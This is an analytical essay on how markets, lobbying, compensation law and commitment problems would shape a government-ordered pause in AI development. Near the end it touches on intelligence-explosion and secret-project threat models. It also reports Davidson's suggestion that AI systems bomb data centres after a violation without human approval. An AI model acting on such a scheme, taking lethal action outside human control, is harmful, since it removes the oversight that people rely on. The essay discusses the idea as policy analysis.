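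This is the strongest evidence for the proposer's claim, because a president who opposes a pause can refuse to negotiate one with China and veto any law that orders one. But his government has been stricter than his posts suggest. The Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring government approval of new models would effectively write the administration's current approach into law.

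Market commentators have also warned against restricting AI. In an interview on 5 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, Clem Chambers, the founder of a financial news company, predicted that shares would drop another 25 percent unless Democrats made clear that they didn't oppose AI, and 30 to 40 percent if they brought in substantial restrictions. EconoTimes' *Chambers Says AI Curbs Could Put U.S. Stocks at Risk* (2026) reports no calculation behind these figures. They are weak evidence about how prices would react, but a government would hear similar warnings in the weeks before it announced a pause.

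### An industry that disagrees with itself

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all called for slower development, whereas the proposer imagined the industry as a single opponent. OpenAI's Sam Altman told *Fortune* that the leading labs might be close to announcing a pact.

The labs may also have had commercial reasons for their proposals. Vice President JD Vance called the proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that large labs can afford the lawyers and safety teams that regulation demands, while smaller rivals can't. A lab that opposes a full pause could therefore still support rules that protect its position. Chipmakers gain nothing from such protection, so they would have to fight those rules without the labs' help.

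On Friday 18 September, customers of AI companies sued over the pact in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, which would make the customers' AI subscriptions less valuable. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, whatever their motives.

The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The suit therefore makes a voluntary slowdown riskier for the companies but does not protect them from an enforced pause, because a company that obeys a government order has made no agreement with its rivals. Executives who really want to slow down have another reason to lobby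 for a law.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Congress rarely voted on AI regulation for most of 2026, so opponents hardly needed to defeat it there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed House committees but none had reached the full House. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Lobbying may have caused some of the delay, but Congress is slow to pass most laws, including ones that no industry opposes.

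By early December lawmakers had put forward three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations of advanced models, and power to block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Relies on outside organisations for testing |
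| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency orders to halt, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |

*Based on Hashim and colleagues' account.*

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. It would let officials limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it, and a low enough limit would amount to a halt. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. However, the Commerce Secretary would hold the emergency powers, and a secretary under a president opposed to a pause would be unlikely to use them to impose one.

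The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies will soften their opposition in case a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, though he admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

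State and local governments could slow the industry without action by Congress. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria on data centres could affect about 45 percent of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. Those moratoria would be far more limited than a pause, but many of the companies that a pause would hurt would also lose money from them, and the companies' opposition had not removed that risk.

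### Would dismantling meet the same resistance?

McCluskey's figures allow a rough test of the proposer's claim that a pause and dismantling would face similar barriers. In his model, a two-year pause costs investors $20 trillion on the first day. If dismantling made every AI company in the model worthless and other companies fell by the same 12 percent as in a pause, investors would lose about $41 trillion, or about twice as much. Voters might well see little difference between the two, since either would cause one of the worst days in stock market history.

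Companies' resistance would probably differ more between a pause and dismantling than the crash would. Dismantling would also end sales of existing models and AI cloud services, so labs and hyperscalers that might have accepted a pause would join chipmakers in opposing it. Phone and computer makers would oppose it too if governments closed the factories that produce their processors. The proposer's claim is therefore more convincing about the crash than about the outcry.

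McCluskey considered only the pause, and he expected less trouble than the proposer did. He wrote on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that the economic damage would create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause". He expected voters' worries about jobs to create significant pressure in the opposite direction, and he couldn't predict what national security officials would want.

The two views can be reconciled because they concern different stages. The proposer was writing about whether governments would start a pause. McCluskey's scenario begins after governments have decided that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, when most of the political argument is over. An industry that failed to prevent a pause would try to influence its terms. In McCluskey's model, shortening the pause from two years to one would save investors about $0.2 trillion on the first day. Persuading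 governments to adopt weak rules for the restart, instead of the moderate ones he assumes, would save them about $2.4 trillion. Lobbyists would therefore gain more by focusing on the restart rules, which are also more technical and attract less attention from voters.

### Paying the losers

A government could try to reduce opposition by compensating those who lose money. Full compensation for the first day's losses would cost $20 trillion, nearly two-thirds of annual US GDP, and no government could borrow that much without causing another crisis. Smaller payments are more realistic, but the government would have to decide whom to pay.

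American law would require little compensation for investors' losses. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the property's market value and exclude the profits its owner hoped to make. If the government seized a company's AI chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied the compensation requirement to raisins that the government had demanded from growers.

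Owners have a weaker claim to compensation when the government bans a use of their property than when it seizes the property. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent war work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. In 2002 the court ruled that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation. Judges would instead weigh the size of the loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the purpose of the rule. Under these precedents, AI companies would probably receive little or no compensation for a two-year ban on training.

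The law is less clear about a government that orders owners to destroy their chips. During the Second World War, the US Army demolished oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court decided in 1952 that the oil companies had no right to compensation. In 1928 it had let Virginia cut down diseased cedars without paying for them, to save nearby apple orchards. A government that believed AI chips threatened everyone's lives could cite both cases, but the chip owners would reply that nobody had proved the danger and that their chips had many harmless uses.

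Plan A could also lead to claims over trade secrets, because it would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a lab might sue for the value of its secrets. American courts would have much less authority over factories in Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose owners would depend on their own countries' laws and on whatever the governments had negotiated.

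Even generous payment for hardware would leave shareholders with most of their losses. Scher puts the price of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at $200,000 to $300,000. Ten million H100s would therefore cost $250 billion to $375 billion, or less than 2 percent of the first day's losses in McCluskey's model. The rest of the loss is growth that investors expected, which the law doesn't protect. Congress could choose to pay more than the courts require. If it paid 14 percent of the loss, as Germany eventually did for its listed utilities, the bill would be $2.8 trillion.

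Payments to small savers would be cheaper and more popular. Giving up to $10,000 to each of the roughly 70 million families with retirement accounts would cost the government at most $700 billion. That could calm many voters, but Nvidia and its largest shareholders would have just as much reason to fight the pause.

Governments might be able to compensate companies without paying them. After the Montreal Protocol, the United States gave CFC producers quotas based on their past output. As CFCs became scarce, their price rose, and Congress introduced a tax in 1989 partly to recover the producers' windfall. Governments could likewise give AI companies exclusive rights to sell their existing models during a pause, or tradable permits to train new ones afterwards. But the permits would be worth more the sooner the pause ended, so their owners would have a reason to press for an early restart.

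Any promise of compensation could also make the problem bigger. If companies expected the government to buy their chips at full price, they could keep building data centres until the announcement, knowing that taxpayers would bear the loss. A cut-off date would help, since the government could refuse to pay for anything companies ordered after it.

The government could become an investor itself. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump said in June 2026 he was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, an idea he and Bernie Sanders share. A 10 percent stake in the frontier labs would be worth $300 billion at the prices in McCluskey's model, and a pause would wipe out about $200 billion of it on the first day. Officials would then have a financial reason to let the labs keep training.

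## How the market's fall could change the policy

If a government orders an AI pause, share prices will react within minutes, and a large enough fall may persuade the government to back down, as President Trump did when he suspended most of his tariffs in April 2025. If investors expect a crash to make the government back down, they have less reason to sell, so prices fall less than the announced policy would justify.

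### Solving for the size of the fall

Let *L* be the fall in the market and *q* the chance that the halt lasts. Suppose that a halt certain to last would take 40 percent off share prices, while one that governments soon lifted would cost nothing:

*L* = 0.4*q*

Suppose also that governments would have a 60 percent chance of keeping the halt if the market didn't move, and that every percentage point of decline lowers this chance by 1.5 points:

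*q* = 0.6 − 1.5*L*

Investors who ignored the second equation would multiply 0.4 by 0.6 and push share prices down by 24 percent. But a fall that large would reduce the chance of a lasting halt from 60 percent to 24 percent, which justifies a fall of only about 10 percent. If investors were instead so sure the government would retreat that they didn't sell at all, the government would feel no pressure, the halt would still have a 60 percent chance of lasting, and shares would be far too expensive.

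Substituting the second equation into the first gives *L* = 0.24 − 0.6*L*. The only solution is a fall of 15 percent, with *q* at 0.375. If investors expected the government to hold firm whatever the market did, the fall would be 9 percentage points larger. The government's willingness to back down also cuts the chance of a lasting halt by more than a third.

If the government were more nervous, so that the halt's chance of lasting dropped by 3 percentage points for every percentage point the market fell, the market would fall 11 percent and the halt would have a 27 percent chance of lasting. If even a quickly lifted halt cost investors 5 percent, the market in the original example would fall 17 percent instead of 15.

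These inputs are invented, and a real government's response is unlikely to be proportional to the fall. It might ignore a 10 percent fall and panic at 20 percent. American stock exchanges close for the day once the S&P 500 has fallen 20 percent in a day, so a fall as large as McCluskey's median estimate of 27.8 percent would probably take at least two days, giving officials a night to reconsider. The pressure on the government might also fade. After the first month, it would already have suffered much of the political damage, and AI companies that had lost half their value would have less money for lobbying.

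### Why officials would struggle to read the price

A government might reasonably want to use share prices to judge how much damage a pause would do. Investors may know more about this than officials, and a sensible government would want to lift a ruinous pause. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) explains why using prices this way is difficult.

A company's board might look at the share price when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. A middling price could mean that the chief executive is mediocre and will stay, or that the chief executive is terrible and investors expect the board to find a better one. The board can't tell which, because the price already includes investors' guess about what the board will do.

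An AI pause could create the same confusion. Suppose investors know whether a pause left in force would cut the market's value by 20 percent or 40 percent, but officials don't. Officials want to lift the pause only if the figure is 40 percent, and lifting it would recover half the loss. If investors trust officials to make the right choice, the market falls 20 percent in both cases, since investors expect the larger loss to be halved when the pause is lifted, so officials can't tell from the fall which case they face.

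Officials therefore learn nothing from a 20 percent fall. If they decided to keep the pause whenever the market fell by 20 percent, investors in the severe case would expect no rescue, and the market would fall by 40 percent. Officials would see that and lift the pause. Once investors realised this, the fall would shrink to 20 percent again, and officials would again learn nothing from it. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

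The problem arises only because lifting a pause helps shareholders. When a bank supervisor sells a failing bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, shareholders lose, so worse news about the bank always lowers its share price and the supervisor can interpret the price easily.

In Bond and colleagues' model, officials can learn from prices only if they already have good information of their own. In the example, officials with a forecast accurate to within 5 percentage points could tell a 20 percent loss from a 40 percent loss, because no such forecast could fit both. If the forecast could be off by up to 15 points, they couldn't tell which loss was right when it fell between 25 and 35 percent. When officials have moderately good information, the model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them officials misread the market and intervene too much or too little. These mistakes occur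 even though the model assumes that investors know the truth perfectly, which they wouldn't in a pause.

The paper suggests several remedies, including a prediction market on the intervention itself. A contract that paid $1 if governments lifted the pause would trade near $1 in the severe case and near zero in the milder one, so officials could tell the two apart even though share prices had fallen equally. They could also publish their own information or compare the prices of several securities. For example, a restart next year would do little to help a company repay a loan due in three months, so the loan's price should reflect the immediate damage more clearly than a share price does.

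Investors with the best information may also avoid trading on it. Suppose an investor discovers that a pause will hurt a company far more than others expect. Its shares trade at $80 and will fall to $60 if the pause stays, so the investor could borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for a profit of $20 each. But if heavy selling alerted officials and they lifted the pause, the shares might rise to $95, and the investor would lose $15 on each. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) show that this risk makes informed investors reluctant to trade heavily when the news is bad, which is when the government most needs the information. Prices therefore become less informative as the government becomes more willing to act on them.

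### What a firmer commitment costs

In the worked example, the market falls by 4 more percentage points for every 10 points of added confidence that a halt will last. If a government could prove that it would never lift the halt because of a crash, the chance of a lasting halt would stay at the full 60 percent, but the market would fall 24 percent instead of 15.

A pause that looks easy to undo would therefore cause a smaller market fall when it is announced, partly because people doubt it will last. AI companies would be among the doubters, and might keep their training teams together and go on ordering chips. The other government in the deal would have doubts too. If Chinese leaders expected an American president to abandon the pause after a week of falling stock prices, they would have good reason to prepare for a race, and the Americans would notice the preparations.

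If compute is destroyed, a later government can't restart the industry just by signing an order. Rebuilding would take so long that a repeal would bring back little of what shareholders had lost, so they would have less reason to lobby for one.

But the government can still cancel an order to dismantle until the machines are gone. If completing the dismantling would cut the market by 57 percent, roughly what McCluskey's figures imply, and the government were as nervous as in the original example, the market would fall only 18 percent on the announcement, because investors would see about a one in three chance of the dismantling going ahead. A government that wanted to commit fully would have to destroy the equipment quickly, before opposition could build, and that would bring the full loss almost at once.

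One milder way to bind a government is to require notice before it withdraws. Countries that leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice, and a pause agreement could require six. After a government announced its withdrawal, companies would have to wait six more months to resume training, which would cost them about 3.4 percent of the value of their AI profits at a 7 percent discount rate. The rule would also prevent a decision made in a panic from taking effect immediately. In McCluskey's median case, the market recovers more than a third of its initial loss within a year, so a government that had to wait would be under less pressure than on the first day.

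*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online essay, is much more pessimistic about how commitments would work. It quotes antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, who thinks that politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift and that rational people would foresee this. But antra also doubts that a ban on training could go unbroken for more than three or four years. Both claims could be true if the law stayed in force while secret projects ignored it. That would be terrible for shareholders in law-abiding companies, because those companies would lose business to secret projects that the shareholders couldn't invest in.

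### How long would a deal last?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is not much more optimistic than the group's estimate for Plan S, which it expects to last a decade or so.

If the risk of collapse were the same every year, a 48 percent risk over ten years would mean a little over 6 percent a year and about 12 percent over the first two years. At a 7 percent discount rate, the possibility of an early collapse would reduce investors' loss from 50 percent of the value of AI profits to about 38 percent. This assumes companies could return to full speed as soon as the deal collapsed, or after ten years if it held.

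This probably exaggerates the benefit to shareholders. Under Plan A, the deal's collapse is supposed to end with both countries' newer data centres destroyed, and a weakened deal might leave companies facing all the restrictions without any certainty.

The risk would also change over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on LessWrong, predicts that enforcement will be weakest at the start, when it matters most, and will improve as AI systems get better at detecting cheating. Investors' hopes of a collapse would then be highest in the first few years. AI shares could slip further during a long quiet period, simply because the deal was surviving.

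Other pressures grow with time. *Introducing Plan A* argues that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips would need somewhat more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better algorithms and chips would make it possible to train dangerous systems on ever smaller clusters, which inspectors are less likely to find.

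### What happens if the deal fails

Since a deal has a good chance of failing, it matters how dangerous the world would be afterwards. Supporters of dismantling AI compute think this would be clearly safer than a pause if the deal failed, because the long rebuilding period would give governments time to negotiate a new one.

Under Plan A, by contrast, the world would keep adding chips. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson warns that these chips are "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with little human help. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. Davidson expects compute to grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion would then go 5 × 5, or 25, times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have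 taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The last figure is hard to take literally. Some experiments take a week however many chips a company owns, and researchers can't plan the next one until they have the result. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to respond. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that regulators had banned, and a company that cheated could use all of them at once.

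How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly make things worse. If the risk were only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

Davidson also doubts that leaders would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy each other's data centres, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheating country from quickly rebuilding. By the 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

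The market would influence policy most in such a crisis. If leaders hesitated for a few days while share prices collapsed, the intelligence explosion might be over before they decided. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a violation, without human approval. Taking politicians out of the decision would make the threat credible, but investors would then have to price in the chance of a false alarm for a decade.

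Dismantling has its own safety problems. An AI Futures Project author argued on LessWrong that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more. In a world without advanced chips, the same project might be the only one of its kind, and after ten years of better algorithms it could be close to automating AI research. The person who proposed dismantling replied that chips wear out and that a secret AI would have few robots and computers to take over. Another commenter thought that a deal that neither advanced nor used AI would waste the time it bought, since capable AI systems could help with safety research.

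Davidson prefers a third approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let companies improve their software slowly. He concedes that progress through bigger models is probably safer in itself, because people can more easily follow how those models reason. But governments could switch from his approach to building hardware later, whereas switching the other way would mean destroying years' worth of hardware. His plan would probably hurt investors in chipmakers more than Plan A would, and investors in AI labs less. It would also avoid creating trillions of dollars of new assets that their owners would fight to keep.

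### Softening the fall without weakening the halt

In the worked example, the market falls by 0.4 × *q*, where 0.4 is the loss from a lasting halt and *q* is the chance that the halt lasts. Governments can reduce the fall by lowering either number, but lowering *q* means the halt is less likely to last. Reducing the loss makes a lasting halt more likely, because a smaller crash puts less pressure on the government to end it. If the loss were 0.3, the market would fall 12 percent instead of 15, and the chance of a lasting halt would rise from 37.5 to 41 percent.

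The most direct way to do this is to let companies keep selling their existing models. This preserves current revenue, and most proposals for a pause already allow it. But the chips would stay in place, and companies could use them for secret training. Inspectors would need devices to check that data centres were only running finished models. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first set at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at no more than 1 percent. These costs are trivial compared with a loss of several trillion dollars. The larger drawback is that an industry still earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year can afford to campaign for an early restart.

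Publishing clear conditions for lifting the pause could reassure both investors, who fear that governments will keep it after it has served its purpose, and safety researchers, who fear that governments will end it too soon. It would lower the chance of an endless pause in the mixture formula, and perhaps the premium for political risk as well. Clear conditions would help most in a short pause, because in a long one the delay itself would cause most of the damage.

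They are also difficult to write. In its June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic called for a worldwide pause and acknowledged that a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Hahn objects in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the report answers none of these questions. For instance, it doesn't say how well researchers would have to understand an AI system's inner workings before development could resume.

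Plan A has a similar gap. A critic of the AI Futures Project pointed out on LessWrong that the scenario describes in detail how countries would watch each other's chips but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, when a Chinese company finds a risky new training method in 2031, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that muddling through in the open was still an improvement on the present. That may be true for safety, but investors can't put a probability on how such a negotiation would end.

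A strict test for ending the pause could even make the fall larger. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't learned to make AI systems reliably share human values. Investors who doubted that researchers would ever succeed would treat the pause as a permanent ban. A fixed end date would be easier to price, but it would require governments to let development restart whether or not it was safe.

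Friedman recommends phasing the limits in, starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections, along with outside arbitrators and concessions that each side can take back. This lowers the first stage's cost, but investors would look ahead to the next one. If the first stage alone would lower the market by 5 percent, both stages together would lower it by 25 percent, and investors think the second is 50 percent likely, the market falls 15 percent at the start and another 10 points if the second stage arrives. Two smaller falls may be easier for a government and for indebted funds to survive than one large one. Between the stages, AI companies would keep improving their models, and opponents would have a second chance to stop the policy.

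Advance notice changes the total loss even less. If a two-year pause starts a year after the announcement, investors lose about 12 percent of the value of a steady stream of AI profits instead of 13. Notice would help by giving companies time to renegotiate debts and supply contracts, which could prevent some bankruptcies. But AI companies would spend that year training the largest models they could, and antra expects any serious threat of regulation to scatter chips onto the black market immediately. A government that needed to know where the chips were would do better to count them before announcing the pause.
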